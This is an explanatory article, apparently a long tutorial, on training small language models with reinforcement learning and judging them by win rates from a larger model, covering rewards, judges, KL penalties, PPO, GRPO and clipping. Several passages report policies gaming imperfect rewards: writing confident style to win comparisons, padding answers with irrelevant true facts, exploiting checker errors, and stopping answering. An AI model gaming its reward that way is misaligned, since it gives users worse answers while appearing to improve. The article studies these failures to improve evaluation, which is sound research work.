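# Testing small language models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning by win rates from a stronger model

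## What is being trained, and what a win rate is

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers often use it to improve how small language models answer questions. Here, "small" means up to about 8 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. To test whether the training worked, many of them use a larger language model to compare the trained model's answers with another model's. The win rate is the share of questions on which the larger model picks the trained model's answer.

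Suppose a researcher sets aside 200 questions that play no part in training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters answers them once before training and once after. A larger model then reads each question with both answers, unlabelled, and picks the better one. If it picks the trained model's answer 120 times, the win rate is 60%.

A model that had gained nothing from training would have a win rate of about 50%, not zero, because the larger model is choosing between two answers. A win rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the new answers are correct, since both answers to a question may be wrong, or both right. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one. The win rate also depends on the opponent, so the same trained model would win less often against a stronger one.

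The sizes in this example are ordinary. Han and Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Instruction Following and Math Reasoning* (2025) tested a model of half a billion parameters on 200 prompts and reported win rates of up to 0.695. *GOPO* (2026) proposes a new training method, tests it on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and reports win rates of at most about 0.6 against models trained with an established method.

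### The vocabulary of the training

A language model first learns to continue text rather than to answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large model at this stage receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects much of this by training the model to imitate, word by word, good answers to example questions.

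*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the imitation target does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. Reinforcement learning works on whole answers instead, and it can push the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones.

In this setting the model in training goes by the name of policy: a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. During training, software repeatedly draws answers from the policy according to those probabilities. Each answer drawn is a rollout, and each rollout receives a reward, the number that training tries to raise. (The update formulas, which turn rewards into changed probabilities, come later.)

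*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of how models learn to flatter their users, uses a typical set-up. The policy is a 3-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions. It produces eight rollouts for each prompt. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scores each rollout based on the user's message and a written rubric. Each training batch holds 128 rollouts from sixteen prompts, and training runs for 1,000 steps. The prompts come from two public collections that also record which answers people preferred, but this stage of training uses only the larger model's scores.

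A large model's score is one possible source of reward. Another is a reward model, which researchers train on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and which then outputs a number for any single answer. A third is a verifiable reward, which comes from a fixed check instead of a model, such as whether the final number in a solution matches the known result. The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe that added this method as a last stage after supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

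The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Each rollout's probability under the current policy is divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over rollouts, measured in nats. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained models to search the web and write up an answer, stopped training its 13-billion-parameter model at 6.8 nats. At that distance, a typical rollout, including both the browsing and the answer, is roughly 900 times as probable under the trained policy as under the original policy.

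Researchers commonly subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues use it to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep it from producing text unlike what the reward model was trained on. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, not whether its answers have improved.

The judge is a language model, usually larger than the policy, that picks the better of two answers, one from the policy and one from the comparison model. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, distinguishes this kind of judge, which compares the two answers directly, from a reward model, which scores each answer separately so that the higher score wins.

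Papers use "win rate" for both. Han and Zhang's figures are based on scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) moves further from direct comparison. It uses the average and spread of reward-model scores on 200 prompts to calculate the probability that a trained model's answer would outscore an SFT model's answer. No model compares the answers in pairs. If the same reward model also supplied the reward in training, this win rate mostly confirms that training raised the score it was designed to raise.

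### Three kinds of question

How much a win rate can add depends on what sort of question the model is answering.

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, which a script can compare with an answer key. Lambert describes two ways to get the letter from the model. The older one turns off randomness and has the model output A, B, C or D immediately. The newer one lets the model reason at length and requires it to end with a fixed phrase containing the letter, which the script extracts. Both methods produce an accuracy that can be interpreted without a second model.

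Short factual answers also have a key, but a correct answer may not match it word for word. If the key is "Canberra" and the model writes a full sentence naming Canberra as the capital of Australia, an exact string comparison fails. Nakano and colleagues had this problem when they tested their long-answer model on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, so they fine-tuned another model to extract the short answer from the long one. A language model can also do the matching. In *Typhoon-S* (2026), a larger model compares the response with the correct answer and marks them as matching or not, with no partial credit. The paper calls this model a judge, but it checks one response against a key instead of picking the better of two answers.

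Long free-form answers can't be checked against an answer key, because many different answers can be good. For example, one question in the *WebGPT* test set is why people decided that certain words are "bad" and unfit for social settings, and many quite different paragraphs would answer it well. Researchers long scored such texts by word overlap with a reference text, most often using ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their human raters on about 57% of pairs of summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from the model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. *WebGPT* used human comparisons as its main measure partly because earlier work had found word overlap meaningless for long answers.

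Scores on questions with an answer key also don't reliably show whose open-ended answers people will prefer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares a raw 13-billion-parameter model with a version fine-tuned on conversations. The raw model scored competitively on conventional benchmarks, but people often did not prefer its answers to open-ended questions. In one example, both models are given a multiple-choice question about the Federal Reserve buying bonds. Their answers differ on the follow-up, which asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. The raw model repeats itself about the money supply, while the fine-tuned one explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

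Win rates are useful for questions that have no answer key. Asking which of two answers is better requires neither a definition of a perfect answer nor an absolute scale. Zheng and colleagues note that scores given to single answers may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more when the judge model changes. A checklist written for each prompt offers some middle ground between an answer key and a judge's preference. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest museum exhibits. Some of its items are factual, such as whether the response names exactly five artifacts, but others are matters of opinion, such as whether it conveys intrigue. Where an answer key exists, accuracy should be the main result, because a win rate would replace a known fact with a judge's preference. Han and Zhang divide their tests this way, using an exact-match script to score 1,000 arithmetic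 puzzles and the reward model only for open-ended prompts.

### From human raters to model judges

The first win rates of this kind came from human raters. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and paid raters to choose between each model summary and a human-written one. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. This was strong evidence for the training method, but it was expensive to obtain. Collecting the training comparisons took raters thousands of hours, and the researchers gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed.

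Long answers take even longer to compare. For *WebGPT*, a rater had to read two answers with their references, mark which claims the references supported and then choose between the answers, which took about ten minutes on average. At that pace, the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons would have taken some 3,600 hours. Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The raters and their instructions also differed between the two tests, so the opponent doesn't fully explain the gap. Reinforcement learning by itself helped less, with raters preferring the largest model trained that way to its supervised starting point 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues called human evaluation noisy and expensive, and used a reward model instead of people for their experiments on model size.

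In 2023 several groups used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to make the comparison. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *AlpacaFarm* that 1,000 judgments by language models cost $6, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. The 200 comparisons in the opening example would cost a little over a dollar instead of about sixty. They assembled 805 test instructions and measured each model's win rate against one fixed OpenAI model. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44% to 55%. AlpacaEval, the public benchmark that followed, kept the same format.

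*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, used GPT-4 as a proxy for human evaluation, both to reduce cost and because the true reward is unknown outside artificial tasks. Judged by GPT-4 against human-written summaries, the new method had a win rate of 61%, and the competing reinforcement-learning method had 57%. A small human study found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues, who made "LLM-as-a-judge" the standard name for the practice, reported agreement above 80% on their own questions, again about the human level. This agreement, more than the lower price, allowed researchers to treat the model's judgments as a replacement for human evaluation.

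Faster judging then changed what people measured. *GOPO* has GPT-5 compare two training methods at matching steps throughout a run, which few groups could do with human raters. The older test set is also still in use. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) uses the 805 AlpacaEval prompts but replaces the benchmark's usual opponent with two others, and it warns that its values are therefore not comparable with the public leaderboard or with other papers. Human raters now appear mainly in the wording of the judge's instructions. The prompt in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, tells the judge to give "the ranking that the majority of humans would give", so the judge is predicting a human preference, and nobody checks each prediction.

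### Three claims in one number

When a paper reports that a trained model wins 60% of comparisons, readers tend to accept that training changed the model, that its answers got better, and that the judge can tell better answers from worse ones. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The easiest thing to establish is that training changed the model. A rising reward or a growing KL divergence is enough to show this without a judge, but neither shows that the model improved. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) trained several models on grade-school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model reached the highest reward, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the highest accuracy. A higher reward therefore does not necessarily mean that one model answers better than another. The result does not prove that optimizing for reward harmed accuracy, because the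 two models had different starting points.

Testing whether the answers got better requires a standard independent of the training reward. Stiennon and colleagues used human raters. They trained a series of policies to optimize an early reward model more and more strongly. Raters liked the summaries more at first, then less as optimization increased. Under the strongest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

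Whether the judge can tell which answer is better depends on the question as well as the judge. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary math problem that GPT-4 solved correctly on its own but misjudged when shown two proposed solutions. Being able to answer a question therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can judge other models' answers to it.

In the opening example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model might have learned to write longer and more confident answers containing the same facts. If the judge favours that style, the win rate could reach 60% with no gain in accuracy. Or the model might have stopped making a subtle factual error that the judge does not detect. Its answers would then be better, but the win rate would stay near 50%.

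## Choosing the questions, the reward and the starting model

The reward largely determines whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the opening example learns better facts or only a more confident style. The choice of reward depends on the questions, because a fixed check works only for questions that have an answer key.

### Questions with an answer key

The simplest reward is exact match. A script removes capitals, punctuation and articles from the answer and the key, then gives 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. This takes almost no compute, but it can mark a correct answer wrong. For example, if the key is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra, Australia" earns 0.

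Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the answer's words that are in the key, recall is the share of the key's words that are in the answer, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the key is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra, Australia" has precision 1/2 and recall 1, so it earns 2/3. The answer "not Canberra" also earns 2/3, because F1 doesn't measure meaning.

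*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) tested both rewards on a model of 0.8 billion parameters that could search Wikipedia before answering. The researchers trained it nine times, using three seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices) for each of three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any properly formatted answer. Within the first 180 steps, average exact-match accuracy reached 0.271 with the exact-match reward, 0.305 with F1 and 0.307 with the minimum added. The untrained model scored 0.092. The exact-match reward gave the lowest accuracy with every seed, even though the test also measured exact match.

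Their explanation is that such a small model rarely produces an exact match, so all five rollouts to a question often score 0. The update they used relies on differences in reward among those rollouts, and there are none when every reward is 0. F1 still gives a near miss a higher reward than a complete miss. They did not record how often all-zero groups occurred, so the explanation is untested. One exact-match run recovered to 0.318 later in training, which suggests that this reward may just take effect more slowly.

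Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with larger models and a different update in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.422 on exact match when trained on exact match, and 0.391 when trained on F1. The F1 model had increasingly stopped answering, which the reward did not discourage because a missing answer and a wrong answer both score 0. When they subtracted 0.1 from the reward for not searching and 0.1 for not answering, the F1 model reached 0.429.

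The F1 reward in the smaller study had no such penalty, and that model kept answering, so it is unclear when the problem arises. Partial credit can help a weak model start learning, but anyone using it should track how often the model answers at all.

A language model can replace the string comparison, though this means running another model on every rollout. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact match for one question set, but for several others, including TriviaQA, it has an 8-billion-parameter model check responses against the correct answer. *Glance-or-Gaze* (2026) instructs its checker to accept "Paris, the capital of France" where the key is "Paris", and to reject an answer whose extra details make it wrong.

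The checker also makes mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) works out their effect. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and *b* the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so the difference is 1 − *a* − *b*. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of right ones, the difference falls from 1 to 0.75. Random errors of this size mainly weaken the training signal. Consistent errors are more harmful, because the policy can learn to produce the kinds of wrong answer the checker accepts.

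### Questions without one

For long answers, a learned reward model is the cheapest option once someone has collected the preferences to train it. It captures broad qualities that raters liked, but it is less reliable on facts. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, took inaccurate answers from models instructed to make subtle errors and from models that erred on their own. Reward models had more difficulty when all the wrong answers were of the second kind. A policy also errs on its own during training, so a reward model's success at spotting deliberate errors probably overstates its usefulness.

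A judge needs no preference data of its own and can follow written criteria, but a large judge is slow because it must read every rollout. It also has to check facts from its own knowledge. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares a judge's scores with those of methods that look facts up, and concludes that the judge alone is not enough to ensure factual accuracy.

Looking facts up is more thorough. VeriScore, a widely used method, uses a language model to split an answer into separate factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each claim, and uses a model to mark each one as supported or not. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports measurements from 50 answers. Each took about 33 searches and 336,000 tokens (word pieces) of model input. One answer took almost four minutes with the steps run in sequence and 11 seconds with them run in parallel. The method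 checks only whether the claims are true, not whether they answer the question.

### A reward for factual answers, worked through

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a Meta study first posted in August 2025, tried to combine these strengths. An answer with T factual claims, of which F are supported, earns

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

where W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if it does not. The weights λ and μ determine how much detail and the judge's preference count. Output in the wrong format earns −1 whatever its content.

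The table shows the first two terms for four possible answers, with an illustrative λ of 0.1 and natural logarithms.

| Supported claims | Plain precision, F/T | F/(T + 1) | 0.1·log(1 + F) | Sum of the two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 20 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| 40 of 45 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 1.24 |

Plain precision ranks the one-fact answer above the answer with 20 supported claims, so a model trained on it can raise its reward by making fewer claims. The 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero reverses that ranking, but an answer with ten correct claims still scores higher than one with 40 correct claims and five errors. The detail term puts the longer answer ahead.

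Rewarding detail can also encourage a model to add correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

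The W term is meant to prevent this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model from which training starts, writes a reference answer to the question and then judges whether the policy's answer is better.

For the final test, the researchers used GPT-4o as the judge and the original, slower VeriScore in place of their faster version, which had cut the checking time from two minutes to under five seconds per answer. They averaged the results over six sets of questions:

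| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% by definition |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

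The main reported model was trained on precision and the judge's preference, without the detail term. Its share of unsupported claims (the paper's "hallucination rate") fell by 23.1 points, and its number of supported claims rose by 23%. Training on precision alone did not shorten the answers either, perhaps because the extra 1 in the denominator already penalises very short ones. But it made the answers less relevant, and adding the detail term made this worse.

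The win rate averaged 54.4% but varied widely, from 47.1% on Factory, a set of deliberately hard questions, to 65.2% on LongFact, where the task is to write several paragraphs about a specific object or concept. On AlpacaFact, a set of 241 fact-seeking instructions, the win rate was 50.4%, or about one answer more than half.

These win rates are close to what the researchers trained for. Beating the base model's answer added 0.1 to the reward, about as much as a ten-point gain in precision, and the test measured how often the trained model beat the base model. Adding this term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. That is good evidence that the term protected overall quality, but weaker evidence that a judge prefers more factual answers, since without the term the judge chose them less often than the base model's. The test used a different judge from training, so the gain was not limited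 to the preferences of the 8-billion-parameter training judge. However, no human raters checked the result. The paper cites an estimated cost of $4 per answer for human fact-checking.

Two other comparisons in the study show that win rate and factual accuracy can move in opposite directions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had a precision of 38.3%, against 51.4% for the related model without reasoning training, yet GPT-4o judged QwQ's answers better 68.0% of the time. Direct preference optimization raised the 8-billion-parameter model's precision to 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but lowered its win rate to 37.8%.

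### Choosing the parts of a mixed reward

When a reward combines several terms, their weights matter as much as the choice of terms. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines FactGRPO, a reward that also has a factuality term and a relevance term. The factuality term dominates, so the reward still rises as a model adds true but off-topic claims. FactGRPO scored answers from the model trained with it above those from other methods, but only because the other answers failed its format check.

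*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* does much of the fact-checking before training. The researchers sampled answers from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and turned the supported ones into a checklist for each question. During training, the policy earns reward for covering the checklist correctly and for making claims that a separate truthfulness model rates as likely to be true. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalise length. Computing the factual part of the reward takes about two seconds per answer, after a one-off 20 hours of preparation.

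When the reward mixture was reduced to the truthfulness model as the only factual reward, a 14-billion-parameter policy was more precise than its base model but won only 36.8% of comparisons on LongFact and 15.3% on Factory. Including the checklist raised these win rates to 94.6% and 65.5%. The higher rates are partly due to overlap between the reward and the judge's instructions, because the judge ranked answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, and the checklist directly rewards comprehensive answers.

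Some parts of a mixed reward add very little. *DR Tulu* (2025), a recipe for training models to write research reports, combines a rubric with rewards for citations and format. When training continued from the same point, the average score was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it. Almost every answer met the format requirement early on, and after that the model learned little from that reward. If a paper reports results only for the full mixture, readers cannot tell which parts produced the gain.

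### Small judges and tournaments

A judge used in training must score every rollout, often against several criteria, so researchers have looked for smaller judges. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to decide whether science answers met each item of a rubric. A simple classifier used the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer met the item, so the model did not have to write a verdict. They trained the classifier on GPT-4o's verdicts for 500 answers, which cost about $2.43.

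With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter policy improved from 0.232 to 0.643 on the rubric score. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts produced a policy that scored 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. The difference in total training time was smaller, about nine hours with this reward and eleven with the 8-billion-parameter judge, because judging is only part of the run.

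The larger classifiers, built on 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, agreed slightly more often with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers, but using them as the reward produced worse policies, with scores of 0.588 and 0.506. They gave many rollouts nearly the same high probability, which may have left too little difference between rollouts for the policy to learn from.

GPT-4o also did the final scoring, so part of the gain may come from learning GPT-4o's preferences. Xie and colleagues provide two other checks. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answer to the untrained one's on 72 of 100 questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with an answer key, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Both checks support the claim that training helped, but neither compares the policy trained with the small judge to the one trained with the larger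 judge.

Another approach compares the rollouts with one another. A judge that scores each answer separately may give similar scores to all the rollouts for a question, especially once the policy has learned to meet the easy criteria. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses knockout tournaments. In one version, software randomly pairs eight rollouts to the same prompt, and a 72-billion-parameter judge picks the better of each pair. The four winners meet in a second round and the last two in a final, for a total of seven comparisons. Each win earns a point. After one or more tournaments, each with new pairings, the software rescales the points so that the best rollout in the group earns 1 and the worst earns 0, then adds a reward for correct format.

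On a test of long research reports, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 52.3 after 600 training steps with three tournaments per prompt. Comparing all 28 pairs of rollouts gave 46.3, and scoring each rollout separately gave an average of 39.0 across five variants. Training with tournaments was still slow, taking 68 hours, compared with 89 for all pairs and 11 for separate scores.

The best number of tournaments is uncertain. Three were better than four after 600 steps, by 52.3 to 46.3, but worse after 1,100 steps, by 47.8 to 55.0. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

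The main results also used the same judge for training and testing. When Yang and colleagues rescored the 600-step models with a judge not used in training, the tournament versions scored 38.6 to 43.1 and every alternative scored 35.5 or less, so the gain is unlikely to have come only from fitting the training judge. The advantage was much smaller on a set of medical questions, where the best tournament version scored 52.5 and the all-pairs version scored 51.7.

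A tournament reward is a win rate among the policy's own answers. The best of eight poor answers still earns the full tournament reward, and the average reward does not show whether the policy is improving. A win rate against a fixed comparison model, preferably from a different judge, is needed to show that. (What happens when a policy learns to satisfy its judge too well comes later.)

### Why supervised fine-tuning usually comes first

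Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces sometimes. If almost every rollout has the wrong format or misses the point, there is little to reward. Supervised fine-tuning gives the policy a usable starting point. (Very weak starting models raise problems of stability that a later section takes up.)

Chen and colleagues had the base model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and kept the most precise answer to each for supervised fine-tuning. They found that this stage made reinforcement learning more stable and improved the answers it produced. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, nearly half of the total improvement, but reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then raised both figures. A win rate against the base model measures the combined effect of both stages,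 so a claim about reinforcement learning alone also needs a comparison with the supervised fine-tuned model.

*FALCA* (2026), which trains a search model to look for evidence against its own hypotheses, makes that comparison. The model scored 60.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 64.7 after further training with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the procedure, and reinforcement learning improved how it used the results.

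Starting reinforcement learning from a supervised fine-tuned model is not always better. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a 14-billion-parameter model scored higher on three of four factual benchmarks when training started from the pretrained model than when it started from a fine-tuned version. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew. Their fine-tuning examples came from a larger reasoning model, whereas Chen and colleagues used the base model's own best answers, so the source of the examples may matter as much as whether to use them.

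The prompt is also part of the starting point. Jayadas and colleagues found that, before any training, replacing a long system message with a short user message multiplied their model's exact-match accuracy by 6.6. Choosing among twelve wordings multiplied it by about another 1.7, and the best training run then multiplied it by 3.8. If they had tuned the prompt only for the trained model, much of the apparent benefit of training would have come from the prompt.

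### Keeping training and test questions apart

Training questions should resemble those that people will ask, and the reward must distinguish good answers from bad ones. Chen and colleagues first tried to pick out fact-seeking questions from real chatbot conversations, but the selection was noisy. They then had a larger model write 7,000 questions, using real conversations and fact-seeking prompts as examples. One of these questions was why some materials conduct electricity better than others. They used about 3,000 questions for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

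The researchers took the fact-seeking examples from the part of LongFact they did not use for testing, so the model did not train on the test questions, but its training questions may still share their style. The model also had its highest win rate on LongFact, though other differences between the test sets could explain this. Results on several unrelated sets are therefore more informative than a result on one. Jayadas and colleagues trained on a single dataset and tested on seven, six of which they had not used for training.

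The data must be split into training and test sets by question, not by answer. A dataset may hold several answers to the same question, and if some go into the training set and others into the test set, the model or its judge is tested on a question it was trained on. Xie and colleagues kept all answers to a question in the same set when they evaluated their small judges.

Test questions can influence a result even if the model never trains on them. Researchers usually save many versions of a model during a run and report the best one. Jayadas and colleagues picked the best of roughly 18 to 31 saved versions using the same questions on which they reported accuracy. They acknowledge that this inflates every score, and that only one of the three seeds shows a gap between exact match and F1 clearly larger than the inflation. Researchers can avoid this inflation by using a third set of questions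 to choose the prompt, the reward weights and the saved version, then running the test questions once, after those choices are final.

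## How the reinforcement-learning update works

Once the questions, reward and starting model are chosen, training repeatedly samples answers from the model, scores them and updates the model. The common methods differ mainly in what they compare each answer with and how much they let one update change the model.

### The objective

Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

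The first term favours high-scoring answers. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.05, the penalty for a policy 6.8 nats from its starting point, as in *WebGPT*, is 0.34. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, moving that far improves the objective only if it raises accuracy by more than 34 percentage points.

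The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, this policy answers it correctly 23% of the time when β is 1, 45% when β is 0.5, and over 99.9% when β is 0.1. A high β therefore limits the improvement, however long training runs.

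Whether to keep the penalty depends on the reward. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call it crucial when the reward comes from a reward model, because without it the policy's text becomes less coherent. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that a fixed check, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves, so it sets β to 0 for mathematics. This also saves the memory the reference model would occupy. A judge is a model too, so this argument for dropping the penalty does not extend to policies trained on a judge's scores.

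### One training step

1. The software samples one or more answers to each question in a batch and records how probable each token was. The policy at this moment becomes the "old" policy.
2. The reward function scores each complete answer.
3. The software converts each reward into an advantage, which is how much better the answer did than expected for that question.
4. For each token, it divides the current policy's probability by the recorded one. This probability ratio is 1 at first, because the policy has not changed yet.
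5. It multiplies the ratio by the advantage, and clips the ratio so that there is nothing to gain from moving a token's probability too far.
6. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the total. Tokens from answers with a positive advantage tend to become more probable, and tokens from answers with a negative advantage less so.

Sampling is slow, so the software often makes several updates with the same answers before it samples new ones. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that produced those answers. The later updates use the probability ratio to correct for this difference.

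### PPO and its value function

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO uses a second model, the value function, to estimate the expected reward. In this setting, the value function reads the question and the answer so far and predicts the final reward. If it predicts 0.3 and the answer earns 1, the advantage (the reward minus the prediction) is 0.7. On an easier question, where it predicts 0.9, the same reward gives an advantage of 0.1.

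The value function makes a prediction at every token, so PPO can give different parts of an answer different advantages. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.8 after a sentence, that sentence can receive most of the credit. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the advantages rely on predictions made later in the answer instead of the answer's final reward. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on human preferences, the reward was highest at λ = 1, which ignores the later predictions, and fell steadily as λ decreased.

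PPO also needs a lot of memory. The value function is usually about as large as the policy, and a run may have to hold four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the value function and the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) adds that the reward is usually given only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every earlier token.

### GRPO and a worked example

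*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without the value function. The policy answers each question several times, and the average reward of that group serves as the expected reward:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so when an answer ends correctly, the update reinforces any false sentence in it as much as the rest.

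The table works through this for groups of four.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.71, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.7025 | 0.0043 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the first row, the only right answer gets a strong push upwards, and the three wrong answers share a downward push of the same total size. When all four rewards are equal, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the software adds a small constant to the standard deviation and every advantage comes out as 0. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the way the standard deviation is computed also depends on the software package. The table's values come from dividing the sum of the squared differences by the group size, 4. Dividing by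 3 instead would change the first row to 1.5 and −0.5.

The last row shows a problem with rewards from a judge. A difference of 0.01 between two scores may be noise, yet it produces the same advantages as the difference between right and wrong. Mixed rewards have a similar problem. *EFRame* (2025) notes that when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, a minor term such as a length penalty determines the advantages by itself. The update can then reward a wrong answer for being shorter.

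Values of β are not comparable between PPO and GRPO. In the usual version of PPO for language models, the KL penalty is part of the reward, so multiplying all the scores by ten makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the scores. GRPO adds the penalty after rescaling the rewards, so the same change has almost no effect.

### Clipping

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy generated the answer and 0.26 after a few updates. The ratio of the new probability to the old one is 1.3. A clip limit of 0.2 keeps the clipped ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so it becomes 1.2. PPO and GRPO multiply both the original and clipped ratios by the advantage and use the smaller result.

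If the token belongs to the right answer in the first row of the table, the two results are 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25 and 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The smaller, 2.08, stays the same if the token's probability rises further, so the update stops raising the probability. If the token belongs to a wrong answer, the results are −0.75 and −0.69. The smaller, −0.75, still depends on the actual ratio, so the update continues to lower the probability. Clipping stops the update from moving a token's probability further in the rewarded direction, but never stops it from reversing a move in the wrong direction.

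This token's ratio can still pass 1.2, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens can push it higher. Clipping also does nothing on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per round of sampling, so its clip limit had essentially no effect.

The usual clipping limit of 0.2 comes from the original PPO experiments. Schulman and colleagues compared settings on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with a limit of 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. With no clipping or penalty, it was −0.39, worse than acting at random. Those policies, however, were tiny networks trained from scratch. In Ahmadian and colleagues' language-model experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average,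 and removing it made no meaningful difference. They suggest that a pretrained model needs less protection from large updates because it already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens.

### Groups that carry no signal

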